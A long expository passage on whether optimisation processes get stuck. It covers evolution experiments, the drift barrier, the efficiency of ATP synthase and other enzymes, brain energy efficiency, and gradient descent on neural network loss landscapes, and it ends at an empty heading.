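Differences between the populations suggest that the supply of mutations limits their progress. Three of the nine had evolved mutation rates about 100 times higher than the ancestor's, and these three were the fittest at every time point in the 2015 study. The population Ara+1 comes closer to being trapped. It had the lowest fitness at all three time points and gained only 2.5% between generations 40,000 and 60,000, although the least fit population should have had the most room to improve. Lenski and colleagues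 suggest it is stuck in a region of the landscape with fewer opportunities to improve. Ara+1 has an unusual number of mutations caused by a piece of DNA that copies itself into genes. Such insertions often disable a gene, so they may leave less room for fine adjustment, but the team calls this explanation conjecture.

One population made a much larger change when it evolved to feed on citrate. The medium had contained citrate from the beginning as a chemical additive, but the ancestor couldn't use it and none of the other 11 populations evolved the ability. Feeding on citrate changed how the bacteria compete so much that the standard fitness test no longer works for that population, so the team left it out of the averages above.

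According to Lenski's slides, each population has had billions of mutations. The *E. coli* genome allows only about 14 million single-base changes, so each one has probably arisen more than 100 times per population. If a single base change could have given the ancestor a large benefit from citrate, several populations should have found it. Citrate use therefore probably required a rarer kind of mutation or a combination of mutations. The other populations kept improving on glucose while the citrate in their flasks went unused, so steady improvement doesn't imply that a population will find the best design available.

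### The drift barrier

Even when a beneficial mutation is available, selection may be too weak to preserve it against random drift. Biologists measure the strength of drift by the effective population size, N_e, the size of an idealised population with the same amount of drift. According to *GTDrift*, a mutation behaves as if neutral when its advantage or disadvantage is smaller than about 1/N_e. The geneticist Michael Lynch argues that drift therefore limits how far selection can refine a trait, and biologists call this limit the drift barrier.

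We can calculate the effect from Kimura's formula in the first section. Suppose a DNA site has a better and a worse version, and mutations are rare and equally frequent in both directions. A mutation to the better version is then about e^(2N_e s) times as likely to take over as a mutation to the worse one. Over a long period, the population has the better version a fraction e^(2N_e s)/(1 + e^(2N_e s)) of the time. The table compares a bacterium with an effective population of 10^8 and a mammal with one of 10^4, round numbers for species such as *E. coli* and humans.

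| Advantage of the better version | Time with the better version, bacterium | Time with the better version, mammal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100% | 88% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100% | 55% |
| 1 in 100 million | 88% | 50% |
| 1 in a billion | 55% | 50% |

Mammals carry two copies of most genes, which changes these thresholds by a factor of about two. The barrier also rises if harmful mutations are more common than helpful ones. If they were 100 times as common, and the better version of a site gave a 1 in 10,000 advantage, the mammal would have that version only 7% of the time instead of 88%.

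These small losses add up. If a mammal's genome had 10,000 sites where the better version gives an advantage of 1 in 100,000, about 4,500 of them would have the worse version at any time, and together they would lower fitness by about 4%. A single mutation could improve any of these sites, so none of them is a trap, but new harmful mutations take over at other sites about as fast as selection repairs the old ones. Small populations cross fitness valleys more easily, but they are worse at keeping small improvements. An enzyme can therefore stay below its physical limits even if it isn't on a local peak.

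Mutation rates provide the best-known test. Most mutations that matter are harmful, so selection should favour more accurate DNA copying until the benefit of further accuracy falls below the barrier. In a sexual species, recombination soon separates a gene version that raises the mutation rate from most of the mutations it causes. *The Evolutionary Interplay of Somatic and Germline Mutation Rates* cites Lynch's estimate that this version's disadvantage is therefore about equal to the harm from one generation of extra mutations. If it causes one extra mutation per 100 offspring and each such mutation lowers fitness by 1%, the disadvantage is 1 in 10,000. This is at the mammal's barrier but about 1,000 times the barrier for yeast, which has an effective population of around 10^7.

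Larger populations should therefore have lower mutation rates. *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type* reports that rates per base per generation are 100 to 1,000 times lower in single-celled eukaryotes than in vertebrates. According to *Wanted*, the expected relationship accounts for about 80% of the variation in mutation rates across cellular life. It is less clear whether drift explains the differences among mammals, whose effective population sizes vary much less.

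Growth rates show a similar pattern. *Evolutionary scaling of maximum growth rate with organism size* reports that ciliates, a group of single-celled organisms, grow almost ten times as fast as several other groups with cells of similar size. The few available estimates also suggest that ciliates have effective populations about ten times as large as those of other single-celled organisms with complex cells. This fits the drift barrier, but it is only one comparison, and these groups differ in many other ways.

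Drift also limits how long an uphill walk can be. If each step has to raise fitness by at least 1/N_e, a walk that doubles fitness can have at most about 0.69N_e steps, which is 69 million for the bacterium and 6,900 for the mammal. If fitness doubled over the 336-million-step route described earlier, the average gain per step would be about 2 in a billion. That is too small for selection to act on reliably even in the bacterium, so the population would wander back and forth instead of climbing steadily. Populations therefore can't follow the exponentially long walks in Kaznatcheev's argument by selection alone. Even a walk at the bacterium's limit of 69 million steps, however, would take 14 billion generations at one step every 200 generations.

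## How close evolved designs come to physical limits

Measured fitness landscapes cover a few sites in a gene and Lenski's experiment covers a few decades, so neither shows what selection can reach in billions of years. But researchers can compare some of the machines inside cells with physical limits. The second law of thermodynamics limits how much of its input energy a machine can pass on. The speed at which molecules diffuse through water limits how fast an enzyme can process them. ATP synthase, an enzyme in almost every living cell, is the usual example of a design close to its limit.

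### How ATP synthase works

Cells power most of their activities with ATP, a small molecule that releases energy when it splits into ADP and phosphate. ATP synthase joins ADP and phosphate back together. Toyabe and Muneyuki (2012), in *Single molecule thermodynamics of ATP synthesis by F1-ATPase*, estimate that ATP synthase makes about 95% of a cell's ATP.

The enzyme consists of two rotary motors on a common shaft. The motor called Fo sits in a membrane, and the motor called F1 sticks out from it. Noji, Ueno and McMillan (2017), in *Catalytic robustness and torque generation of the F1-ATPase*, describe how they work together:

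1. Other enzymes pump protons across the membrane. This creates a voltage and a difference in proton concentration, which together push the protons back. Biochemists call this push the proton motive force and measure it in millivolts.
2. A proton enters Fo through a channel that goes only halfway across the membrane. It binds to one of the 8 to 15 identical subunits of a ring, called the c-ring. The ring turns, and after about one full turn the proton leaves through another half-channel on the far side.
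3. The ring turns the shaft, which extends into F1. F1 is a barrel of six proteins with three sites where ATP forms. A stalk along the side stops the barrel from turning with the shaft.
4. The turning shaft forces each site through a series of shapes, in which it binds ADP and phosphate, joins them and releases ATP. Each site makes one ATP per turn, so the enzyme makes one for every 120° of rotation.

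Most of the energy goes into releasing the ATP. According to *How Does F1-ATPase Generate Torque?* (Noji and Ueno, 2022), the biochemist Paul Boyer proposed that the proton motive force mainly lowers the site's affinity for finished ATP. Experiments on F1 running in reverse support this. Without Fo, F1 splits ATP and spins the shaft the other way, and its affinity for ATP rises 235-fold over 60° of rotation. Noji and colleagues put the energy from this tighter binding at 21 to 54 piconewton-nanometres (1 pN·nm is 10^−21 joules), compared with 4 to 17 for splitting ATP.

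### The evidence for near-perfect efficiency

To measure F1's torque, researchers fix the barrel to a glass surface, attach a tiny bead or filament to the shaft and supply ATP. The drag of the water on the bead or filament balances the motor's torque, so they can calculate the torque from the attached object's size and speed. Noji and colleagues report that repeated measurements of F1 from a heat-loving *Bacillus*, the species most laboratories use, gave about 40 pN·nm.

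A torque of 40 pN·nm acting through 120° (2.09 radians) does about 84 pN·nm of work per ATP. In a cell, splitting ATP releases about 48 kilojoules per mole, or 80 pN·nm per molecule. Taken literally, these figures give an efficiency of 105%, which is impossible. A torque of 38 pN·nm would give exactly 100%, so the rounded figures are consistent with 100% efficiency within the likely error, but they are too imprecise to distinguish it from 95%. For *E. coli*, published torques range from 30 to 63 pN·nm, which would give efficiencies from 79% to 166%.

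In 2011, Shoichi Toyabe and colleagues published a more precise experiment, in which they used an electric field to push against the rotation until the shaft was as likely to step backwards as forwards. According to Chapman and Loiselle (2016), in *Thermodynamics and kinetics of the FoF1-ATPase*, the motor stalled at a torque of 31.2 pN·nm, or 65.3 pN·nm of work per 120°. One ATP released 65.2 pN·nm at the concentrations in the experiment.

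### What happens when the motor moves

A stalled motor does no useful work, because power output is torque multiplied by speed and its speed is zero. As *F1 rotary motor of ATP synthase is driven by the torsionally-asymmetric drive* (2016) explains, useful output is also zero when the motor has no load to push against, and it peaks between these two extremes. Lucero, Mehdizadeh and Sivak (2019) similarly object in *Optimal Control of Rotary Motors* that the near-100% efficiency figure comes from measurements near stall in a highly viscous medium, while a working enzyme has to be far from equilibrium.

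The stall experiment showed a sign of losses. The effect of extra torque on the odds of a forward step should depend on the full 120° that the shaft turns, but the data fitted an angle of only 55°. Toyabe's team suggested that some of the steps they saw produced no chemical change, but Chapman and Loiselle calculated that such steps would have bent the straight line in the data into an S-shape. They propose instead that friction inside F1 uses up about half of ATP's energy whenever the shaft moves. However, they suspect that removing the enzyme from its membrane had damaged it, so this friction may not exist in a living cell.

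Toyabe and Muneyuki found much smaller losses. They forced the shaft to turn in the direction that makes ATP, used the bead's random jitter to estimate the heat lost through it, and subtracted this heat from the work they put in. The remaining work matched the energy stored in ATP even at 50 turns per second. A mutant with three altered amino acids did waste energy, so the method can detect losses and the enzyme's sequence affects them. But Toyabe and Muneyuki warn that if the bead and the shaft move too closely together, some of the motor's own losses may count as heat from the bead.

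The definition of efficiency matters here too. *Nonequilibrium energetics of a single F1-ATPase molecule* (2010) reports an efficiency of nearly 100% for F1 running on ATP, but it counts the heat that the bead loses to the water as part of the motor's output. This is reasonable for a motor that has to drag something through water, but the shaft in a cell has no bead to drag. The bead's drag is about 16 million times the shaft's, based on the diffusion rates that Lucero and colleagues give. At 350 turns per second, drag on the bare shaft would dissipate less than a thousandth of a pN·nm per ATP. Almost all the losses in a cell must therefore come from friction in the enzyme and membrane, or from the energy needed to keep the reaction going forwards.

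The enzyme may be less efficient at the speeds it reaches in cells. Kasper and Sivak (2020), in *Modeling work-speed-accuracy trade-offs in a stochastic rotary machine*, note that the experiments reporting near-perfect efficiency turned the shaft 0.1 to 10 times per second, while cells are thought to turn it hundreds of times per second. They also cite a maximum efficiency of 72% in measurements without a significant opposing force. Above 10 turns per second, the shaft in their model increasingly turned without driving the chemistry, and at 100 it drove almost none. A cell could hardly survive with an enzyme like that, so the model probably leaves out something that keeps the real enzyme's rotation coupled to its chemistry.

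The way Fo pushes the shaft may be part of the answer. *Efficiently driving F1 molecular motor in experiment by suppressing nonequilibrium variation* (Mishima, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared a constant torque with a rotating trap that pulls harder when the shaft lags and more gently when it runs ahead. The trap needed less work at every speed tested, and nearly all its waste was the unavoidable drag on the bead. Fo turns the shaft through an elastic connection, which should act more like the trap. In the simulations in *Optimal Control of the F1-ATPase Molecular Motor* (Gupta, Large and colleagues, 2022), slowing down where the shaft met most resistance cut the wasted work by a factor of up to 2.5, but nobody has shown that Fo does this in a cell.

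### An energy balance for the whole enzyme

The efficiency of the complete enzyme also depends on how many protons it uses per ATP. A ring with c subunits carries c protons per turn and each turn makes three ATP, so each ATP takes c/3 protons. At a proton motive force of 200 mV, a mole of protons releases 19.3 kilojoules. The table is based on this force and on Chapman and Loiselle's figure of 50 kilojoules to make a mole of ATP.

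| Ring | Protons per ATP | Force at which the enzyme stalls | Efficiency at 200 mV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 subunits, mammals | 2.7 | 194 mV | 97% |
| 10 subunits, *E. coli* and yeast | 3.3 | 155 mV | 78% |
| 14 subunits, spinach chloroplasts | 4.7 | 111 mV | 56% |

These are upper limits based on the enzyme's structure, and they assume that no protons leak through. They also depend on how many protons the enzyme uses per ATP. Experiments gave 2.9 for yeast and 3.9 for spinach, fewer than the structures imply, and Noji and colleagues say the reason is unclear.

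A larger ring works like a lower gear. It wastes energy when the proton motive force is high but can still make ATP when the force is low, whereas the mammalian ring would stop making ATP below 194 mV. Noji and colleagues suggest that ring sizes reflect the conditions each organism faces. The comparison uses the same force for every ring, so the 56% for spinach doesn't mean that its enzyme is badly designed.

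Any enzyme that makes ATP at a net rate above zero has to waste some energy. Chapman and Loiselle calculate the loss per mole as RT ln r, where R is the gas constant, T is the temperature and r is the ratio of forward to backward reactions. At body temperature RT is about 2.6 kilojoules, so a ratio of 11 wastes 6.2 kilojoules. With 50 kilojoules stored per mole of ATP, the efficiency is 50/56.2, or 89%. The table shows what it takes to get the same net output at different efficiencies.

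| Forward reactions | Backward reactions | Net output | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,010 | 1,000 | 10 | 99.95% |
| 110 | 100 | 10 | 99.5% |
| 11 | 1 | 10 | 89% |
| 10.1 | 0.1 | 10 | 81% |
| 10.01 | 0.01 | 10 | 74% |

Going from 89% to 99.5% takes ten times as many forward reactions, and so roughly ten times as much enzyme. Going from 89% down to 81% reduces the number of forward reactions by only 8%. A cell that has to supply both protons and enzymes would therefore do well near the middle of the table. Jason Wagoner and Ken Dill proposed something similar in *Opposing Pressures of Speed and Efficiency Guide the Evolution of Molecular Machines* (2019). They modelled 11 motors and ion pumps and found the data consistent with a balance at which a small gain in speed would greatly reduce efficiency, and vice versa. ATP synthases leaned towards efficiency, as one might expect of a cell's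 main energy supplier.

### What high efficiency says about the search

If only a very precise design could be efficient, ATP synthase would be impressive evidence that selection can find rare solutions. Lin (2022), in *A general efficiency relation for molecular machines*, argues that efficiency is easier to achieve than this. He models a machine as an electrical circuit in which a fuel such as ATP is the battery. Let E be the energy of one step divided by the thermal energy kT, and let ρ be the battery's resistance divided by the resistance of everything it drives. The maximum efficiency is then

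(1/E) × ln[(ρ + e^E)/(ρ + 1)]

ATP in a cell provides an E of about 24. At that value, the formula gives 97% for ρ = 1 and 71% for ρ = 1,000, so the machine stays fairly efficient even when ρ is a thousand times larger. With an E of 5, the same two values of ρ would give 86% and 3%. Lin concludes that molecular machines are efficient because of the large amount of energy per step, and that they don't need fine-tuning.

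However, Lin's formula describes machines that use up energy to do a task, such as motors that haul cargo. He puts machines that transfer energy from one store to another, such as ion pumps, in a separate class, where any energy used up is waste. ATP synthase belongs to this second class, so the result applies to it only loosely.

Experiments on F1 also suggest that a range of designs can work. Noji and colleagues describe a version without the part of the shaft that extends into the barrel, which still turned in the right direction, but at about one turn per second instead of 200. When researchers changed all the amino acids in the barrel's main contact with the shaft to alanine, which is small and simple, the motor kept 97% of its torque. With glycine, which made this part floppy, it kept 60%. With an unrelated bacterial protein in place of the shaft, it still produced 10% of the normal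 torque. *Torque, chemistry and efficiency in molecular motors* (Mukherjee, Bora and Warshel, 2015) presents a computer model in which the observed torque is compatible with different positions for one of the pauses in F1's rotation.

A crude early version could therefore have been useful and still had room for many small improvements. That would help explain how evolution reached such a good design without crossing wide valleys. This possibility also makes the enzyme weaker evidence that selection can find designs with no useful intermediates.

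High efficiency does not show that ATP synthase is the global optimum. A commenter in *Optima in Evolution*, a discussion on the Peaceful Science forum, points out that the enzyme also has to be fast and resist breakdown. A slightly less efficient version that lasted 15% longer might be fitter, because the cell would replace it less often. Being near a physical limit does rule out large gains in that one quantity. If an enzyme is 90% efficient, a redesign could increase the ATP made from the same proton energy by at most about 11%.

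### How typical ATP synthase is

People cite ATP synthase because it is so efficient, which makes it a biased sample. If only one enzyme in a hundred came near its physical limit, a cell with 1,500 kinds of enzyme would still provide 15 textbook examples. Enzymes chosen without regard to their efficiency would make a fairer test.

Diffusion limits how fast enzymes can work. An enzyme can't process molecules faster than it meets them, which allows about 10^8 to 10^9 reactions per second for each enzyme molecule at a concentration of one mole per litre. Triosephosphate isomerase, which helps break down sugar, reaches about 2 × 10^8. But Arren Bar-Even and colleagues compiled data on several thousand enzymes in *The Moderately Efficient Enzyme* (2011) and found a typical value of about 10^5, at least a thousand times below the limit.

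A typical enzyme can fall short of the physical limit without being stuck on a low peak. Suppose an enzyme accounts for 1% of the time a pathway takes. Doubling its speed saves 0.5% of that time, the next doubling saves 0.25%, and even an infinitely fast enzyme would save only 1%. The gains eventually fall below the drift barrier. Bar-Even and colleagues found that enzymes in central metabolism, where speed matters most, were on average about 30 times faster than those that make more specialised chemicals. This suggests that weak selection explains much of the gap.

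Rubisco, the enzyme that captures carbon dioxide in photosynthesis, typically completes only about three or four reactions per second in plants. It also sometimes captures oxygen by mistake, which wastes the plant's energy. Weak selection can't explain this poor performance. In 2006, Guillaume Tcherkez, Graham Farquhar and John Andrews attributed it to difficult chemistry. They argued that Rubisco can tell the two gases apart better only by working more slowly, and that all Rubiscos may be close to the best possible compromise between speed and accuracy.

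Later evidence has weakened this argument. Avi Flamholz and colleagues (2019) collected data on about 300 Rubiscos and found that most of the supposed trade-offs were weaker than in earlier, smaller samples. In 2020, Dan Davidi and colleagues tested 143 little-studied versions and found a bacterial one that completed 22 reactions per second, six times the median for plants. *A map of the rubisco biochemical landscape* (Noam Prywes and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 99% of the single amino-acid changes in one bacterial Rubisco, a few of which improved its affinity for carbon dioxide. The known trade-offs no longer look like a firm physical limit. However, none of these results shows that a plant could have a Rubisco that is better in every respect, since a faster enzyme may react with oxygen instead of carbon dioxide more often.

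How close the bacterium *E. coli* comes to a limit depends on which limit is used. It swims towards food by sensing whether the concentration of certain molecules is rising. Henry Mattingly and colleagues found in 2021 that cells climb such gradients at more than half the maximum speed possible with the information they collect. In *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules* (2024), they compared that information with the physical limit, which is what a perfect detector could learn from the molecules that reach the cell. The bacteria's sensors collected about a hundredth as much.

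The recurrent laryngeal nerve is a more obvious case of poor layout. It connects the brain to the voice box, but in mammals it runs down into the chest and loops around a major artery on the way. In fish, the equivalent nerve took a direct path to the gills. As necks grew longer, the nerve lengthened without changing its route, and in giraffes it is now about 15 feet long. Signals take ten to twenty times longer than they would on a direct route. The AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares discuss this example in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

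Rerouting the giraffe's recurrent laryngeal nerve would take several simultaneous changes in how the embryo develops, none of them useful alone. The nerve is therefore strong evidence that evolution can get stuck in a local optimum. It is weak evidence that getting stuck does much harm, since few giraffes die because their voice box responds slowly, and the detour probably harms them little.

### How much room is left for a designer

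Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg turned this question into a practical test in *The Wisdom of Nature* (2009), an essay on improving human beings. Anyone who proposes an improvement should be able to explain why evolution has not already made it. They accept three kinds of explanation:

- **Changed conditions.** A trait may have been a good compromise in the past. A brain that used more energy could have been a danger during famines but affordable where food is plentiful.
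- **Different goals.** Selection favours reproduction, while people may want health or happiness in old age.
- **Limits of evolution.** Some designs are out of reach, lie across a valley or need more time than has passed.

Only the last kind involves a failure of the search, so much of the room for improvement could exist even if evolution had found the global optimum of its own landscape.

Yudkowsky and Soares rely mainly on the limits of evolution. They point to the slow spread of mutations, the difficulty of crossing fitness valleys, and the weakness of protein, evolution's main building material. A bond between two carbon atoms in diamond has an energy of about half an attojoule (500 pN·nm), about six times what a cell gets from one ATP. The forces that hold a folded protein in shape are at least ten times weaker than that bond. Yudkowsky and Soares say this weakness makes proteins easier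 to evolve, because a mutation can slightly change a loosely held shape but would seldom turn a tightly bonded structure into something useful.

Weak bonds are also useful in the finished machine. F1 works by repeatedly changing shape, with about 80 pN·nm of energy available for each step. A rigid version would need joints or some other way to move. Protein's weakness is much less clearly a disadvantage in a molecular motor than in armour.

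As an example of what a designer could do, Yudkowsky and Soares describe an artificial red blood cell that Robert Freitas designed in 1998. It is a diamond or corundum pressure vessel one micron across, filled with oxygen at 1,000 atmospheres. Freitas calculated that it would deliver 236 times as much oxygen per unit of volume as a natural red cell, enough for a person to hold their breath for about four hours. Nobody has built one. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this exact design might not work, but they claim that some design could achieve a similar improvement.

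They also point out that aircraft carry loads ten thousand times heavier than any bird can, at more than ten times the speed. But aircraft don't find their own fuel, repair themselves or reproduce. Judging a bird only by its cargo is flawed in the same way as judging ATP synthase only by its efficiency, because many other quantities also affect fitness. Still, a designer who needs only one of those quantities can sacrifice the others, so the comparison does show how much room there is to improve on evolved designs for human purposes.

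Yudkowsky and Soares agree that molecular wheels such as ATP synthase are extremely efficient. A designer could hardly improve the enzyme's use of energy, but might replace the system around it, for example with a machine that runs on electricity and needs no ATP. Engineers, and now AI systems that search for new designs, can consider such a replacement even if every intermediate design would fail.

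The sharpest disagreement is about the brain. Yudkowsky has written that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than thermodynamics allows, partly because neurons have to pump thousands of ions back across their membranes after each signal. Jacob Cannell, an AI researcher, argues in *Brain Efficiency: Much More than You Wanted to Know* (2022) that the brain is close to the practical limits for a computer of its kind.

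The simplest calculation supports Yudkowsky's view. The brain uses about 20 watts, and if its synapses handle 10^15 signals per second, each signal uses 2 × 10^−14 joules. Erasing one bit at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10^−21 joules (Landauer's limit). The brain uses about seven million times as much per signal.

Cannell replies that one signal does far more than erase one bit. A synapse performs something like a multiplication, which takes many basic operations, and each operation needs extra energy to be fast and reliable. The brain must also send signals along its wiring, and he calculates that with ordinary wires this uses more energy than the computation itself. Together, these energy needs account for most of the factor of seven million.

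Critics accept that these energy losses exist but dispute that physics requires them. DaemonicSigil argues in the LessWrong post *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023) that the minimum energy needed to send a signal depends on the technology. Light in an optical fibre, for example, doesn't lose energy with distance the way a signal in an ordinary wire does. If this is right, Cannell has shown that the brain is a good design for its materials, but much better designs may be possible in other materials.

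Even if Cannell is right about energy, a computer could outperform the brain by using more power, without being more efficient. The brain has to fit in a skull, run on food and shed its heat into the blood, while a computer the size of a building can use a million times as much power. Energy per operation also doesn't measure how well the brain uses its operations. Two programs for the same task can differ enormously in speed on the same chip, and no physical limit shows how close the brain's learning methods are to the best ones.

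## Why gradient descent seldom stops at a bad minimum

We often know the best possible result of training a neural network, though we don't know how well the best possible brain or genome would perform. Many training losses can't fall below zero, so a network with a loss close to zero has almost reached the global optimum. Modern networks regularly reach such losses on tasks such as classifying images.

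As Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues recount in *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks* (2014), the small networks of the late 1980s and early 1990s had a reputation for training unreliably. That reputation helped turn researchers towards simpler methods with convex losses, which have no bad local minima. But people who experimented with larger networks noticed that runs from different random starting points ended with very similar performance. These networks seemed to have many minima that performed about equally well.

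### Three papers from 2014

One simple test is to look at what lies between a network's random starting parameters and its trained ones. Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe (2014), in *Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems*, measured the loss along the straight line between the two:

L((1 − α)θ_start + αθ_end), for α from 0 to 1

They did this for seven kinds of network, and in most of them the loss fell smoothly all the way. An image-recognition network had one low barrier near the start. Another model had a poor local minimum on the line, but its actual training path passed well to the side of it.

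Nobody can use this line to train a network, because finding it requires the trained parameters. Gradient descent takes a curved path instead. The team also chose networks known to perform well, and acknowledged that engineers may have found these designs by discarding ones that were harder to train. Later researchers changed the training method and learning rate and produced networks whose loss rises along the line.

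In *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014) proposed that the main obstacles in large networks are saddles, which slow training but don't stop it. Their explanation is much like Fisher's argument about genes. Bray and Dean's work on random landscapes had predicted that almost all stationary points with high loss would be saddles. To test this, Dauphin and colleagues searched for stationary points of a small network trained on shrunken images. The points with higher loss had more downward directions, as predicted.

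Choromanska and colleagues tried to derive this pattern mathematically. Under several simplifying assumptions, they showed that a network's loss has the same form as the energy of a spin glass, a model of a disordered magnet. In a large spin glass, nearly all local minima lie in a narrow band just above the global minimum, and the number outside the band shrinks exponentially as the spin glass gets larger. They conjectured that gradient descent ends in this band.

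The assumptions are the weak point of Choromanska and colleagues' derivation. For example, it treats the inputs on different routes through the network as independent, although in a real network each input feeds many routes. Choromanska and colleagues called some of their assumptions "possibly unrealistic", and *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions* (Baskerville, Keating and colleagues, 2020) describes them as very strong. According to *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks* (2023), more recent work has stopped deriving explicit links between neural networks and spin glasses, and uses spin glasses as a convenient setting for studying gradient descent.

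### Points that only looked stationary

The experimental evidence about saddles also has a problem. Dauphin and colleagues found their stationary points with Newton's method, which estimates where the slope will reach zero from how it is changing. The method can fail where the slope stops changing before it reaches zero.

*Critical Point-Finding Methods Reveal Gradient-Flat Regions of Deep Network Losses* (Frye, Simon and colleagues, 2020) gives an example function that, along one of its two axes, is x⁴/4 − 3x² + 9x plus a constant. Its slope along that axis, x³ − 6x + 9, is zero only at x = −3. But as x falls from 2, the slope shrinks to about 3.3 at x = 1.41 and then grows again. A method that looks for stationary points by making the slope smaller can stop at x = 1.41, while gradient descent from x = 2 would continue to the minimum at x = −3.

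The team then ran a version of Newton's method 100 times on a small network that learned to reproduce images of digits. Only 14% of the runs ended at likely stationary points, while 28% ended in regions like the one around x = 1.41, which the team calls gradient-flat. The rest ended at neither. The flattest points from each run showed almost the same relation between loss and downward directions that Dauphin and colleagues had reported, but the few likely stationary points didn't follow it.

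The earlier experiment may therefore have measured flat regions rather than saddles and minima. This removes some of the evidence for why training works, but it isn't evidence that training gets stuck. It also doesn't change the mathematics of spin glasses.

### How gradient descent leaves a saddle

The simplest saddle is the surface f = x² − y², which rises from the origin along the x axis and falls along the y axis. Its gradient is (2x, −2y), so one step of gradient descent gives

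x_new = (1 − 2η)x
y_new = (1 + 2η)y

With a learning rate of η = 0.1, each step shrinks x by 20% and increases y by 20%. If y starts at one millionth, it reaches 1 after 76 steps. If it starts at a millionth of a millionth, it needs only 152 steps, because the displacement grows exponentially. Gradient descent never leaves if y starts at exactly zero, but a random starting point has no chance of landing on the line y = 0.

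Escape takes much longer if the surface curves down only slightly. For x² − 0.001y², the displacement grows by 0.02% per step instead of 20%. For x² − y⁴, the downward curvature at the origin is zero, so the percentage growth per step shrinks as the starting point gets closer to the saddle. The table shows how long y takes to grow from one millionth to 1, first with exact gradients and then with a random push of about 0.001 added to y at every step.

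| Surface | Steps without noise | Typical steps with noise |
|---|---|---|
| x² − y² | 76 | 40 |
| x² − 0.001y² | 69,000 | 17,000 |
| x² − y⁴ | More than a trillion | 2,500 |

Each training step uses a random sample of the data, which adds noise to the gradient. This noise helps gradient descent escape saddle points, especially the flattest ones, where it moves the parameters to places with a steeper slope.

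Frye's *Finding Critical and Gradient-Flat Points of Deep Neural Network Loss Functions* (2020) summarises the theory that gradient descent ends at a local minimum if every saddle curves down in at least one direction, as the first two surfaces do. Neural networks may not meet this condition. Dauphin and colleagues found that the curvature was close to zero in many directions around the points they examined, and Frye and colleagues suspect that some saddles are more like the third surface.

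Noise from the data doesn't help gradient descent escape every saddle. If two hidden units, the small computing elements inside a network, have identical parameters, they receive the same update from every sample of data. They therefore stay identical, and the network effectively has one unit fewer. Engineers avoid this by giving every unit different random parameters at the start. Even then, as Dauphin and colleagues recount, a network can spend a long time on a plateau where its units all compute nearly the same thing. The loss starts to fall again when small differences between the units have grown large enough for them to specialise.

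### Networks with more parameters than they need

A network can also have no bad stationary points at all in the region it trains in. Suppose that everywhere in this region, the squared length of the gradient is at least c times the loss, for some positive constant c:

‖∇L‖² ≥ cL

The gradient can then be zero only where the loss is zero, which rules out both bad minima and saddles. The condition also gives the speed of training. If the learning rate is small enough, each step lowers the loss by at least half of η‖∇L‖², so

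L_new ≤ L − (η/2)cL = (1 − ηc/2)L

With η = 0.1 and c = 0.2, every step removes at least 1% of the remaining loss. The loss falls to 1% of its starting value within 459 steps, and to 0.01% within 917.

Extra parameters help to satisfy this condition. Let r be the list of a network's errors on its n training examples, and let the loss be half the sum of their squares. Let J be a table with one row for each example, showing how that example's prediction changes with each parameter. The argument then has three steps:

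1. The gradient of the loss is Jᵀr, which adds up the rows of J, each weighted by the error on its example.
2. Its squared length is rᵀJJᵀr. This is at least λ times the sum of the squared errors, where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of JJᵀ.
3. The sum of the squared errors is 2L, so the condition holds with c = 2λ.

The constant λ is positive only if the network can change each prediction without changing the others, which requires at least as many parameters as examples. With 100 parameters and 1,000 examples, some combinations of errors cancel out in the gradient, and training can stop while those errors remain.

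Having enough parameters doesn't guarantee that the condition holds everywhere. Frye describes a tiny network that learns to multiply by one, with two parameters and the loss (ab − 1)². Its squared gradient is 4(a² + b²) times the loss, so the condition holds around a = b = 1 but fails at the origin, a saddle with a loss of 1. A proof that training succeeds has to show that the parameters start in a good region and stay there. In an extremely wide network they do, because each parameter has to move only a little and J hardly changes.

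These proofs require networks far wider than anyone could build. Frye notes that in one proof the width grows with the fourth power of the number of examples. For MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 handwritten digits, that is more than 10^19 units per layer. In another proof the width grows with the 30th power. Real networks train well with a tiny fraction of this width, so the proofs show that the mechanism can work but not that it explains ordinary training.

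### Paths between solutions

When a network has more parameters than it needs, its best solutions usually form curves or surfaces rather than isolated points. For example, the loss (ab − 1)² is zero everywhere on the curve ab = 1, so the parameters can move along it from a = b = 1 to a = 2, b = 0.5 without raising the loss. But the curve has two separate branches, and any path from a = b = 1 to a = b = −1 must pass through a = 0, where the loss is 1.

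A second hidden unit removes this barrier. The loss becomes (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ − 1)², so the first unit's weights can shrink to zero while a₂b₂ grows to 1. The first unit's weights can then grow again with both signs reversed while a₂b₂ shrinks. The two products add up to 1 throughout, so the loss stays at zero.

Something similar happens in real networks, where paths of low loss join solutions from separate training runs. This is called mode connectivity. A straight line between two such solutions usually crosses a barrier, so researchers search for a better path. Yu and Morozov (2026), in *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape*, add ten wave-shaped bends to the straight line. They then use gradient descent to adjust the bends, reducing the total loss at 50 points along the path plus a small penalty for length. The highest loss on the final path is an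 upper limit on the barrier, since a lower path may exist.

One study used two methods to train four types of small network on MNIST. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual method, estimates the gradient from small samples of data, while the quasi-Newton method uses all the data and also takes account of curvature. The quasi-Newton method reached a lower training loss, but in three of the four network types its minima were more isolated, with higher barriers between them than between those found by stochastic gradient descent. Whether solutions are connected therefore depends on the training method as well as the landscape.

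The large number of minima is also less worrying because many of them are equivalent by symmetry. If two hidden units in a layer swap places along with their connections, the network computes exactly the same function. One of Yu and Morozov's networks has two hidden layers of 50 units each, so every solution has about 9 × 10^128 equally good copies.

Mode connectivity means that paths of low training loss connect separately trained networks, so it matters less which solution training reaches, at least for training loss. But researchers find these paths only between networks that have already trained well, so the paths don't show that a network could escape a bad minimum or that no bad minima exist.

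### Networks that do get stuck

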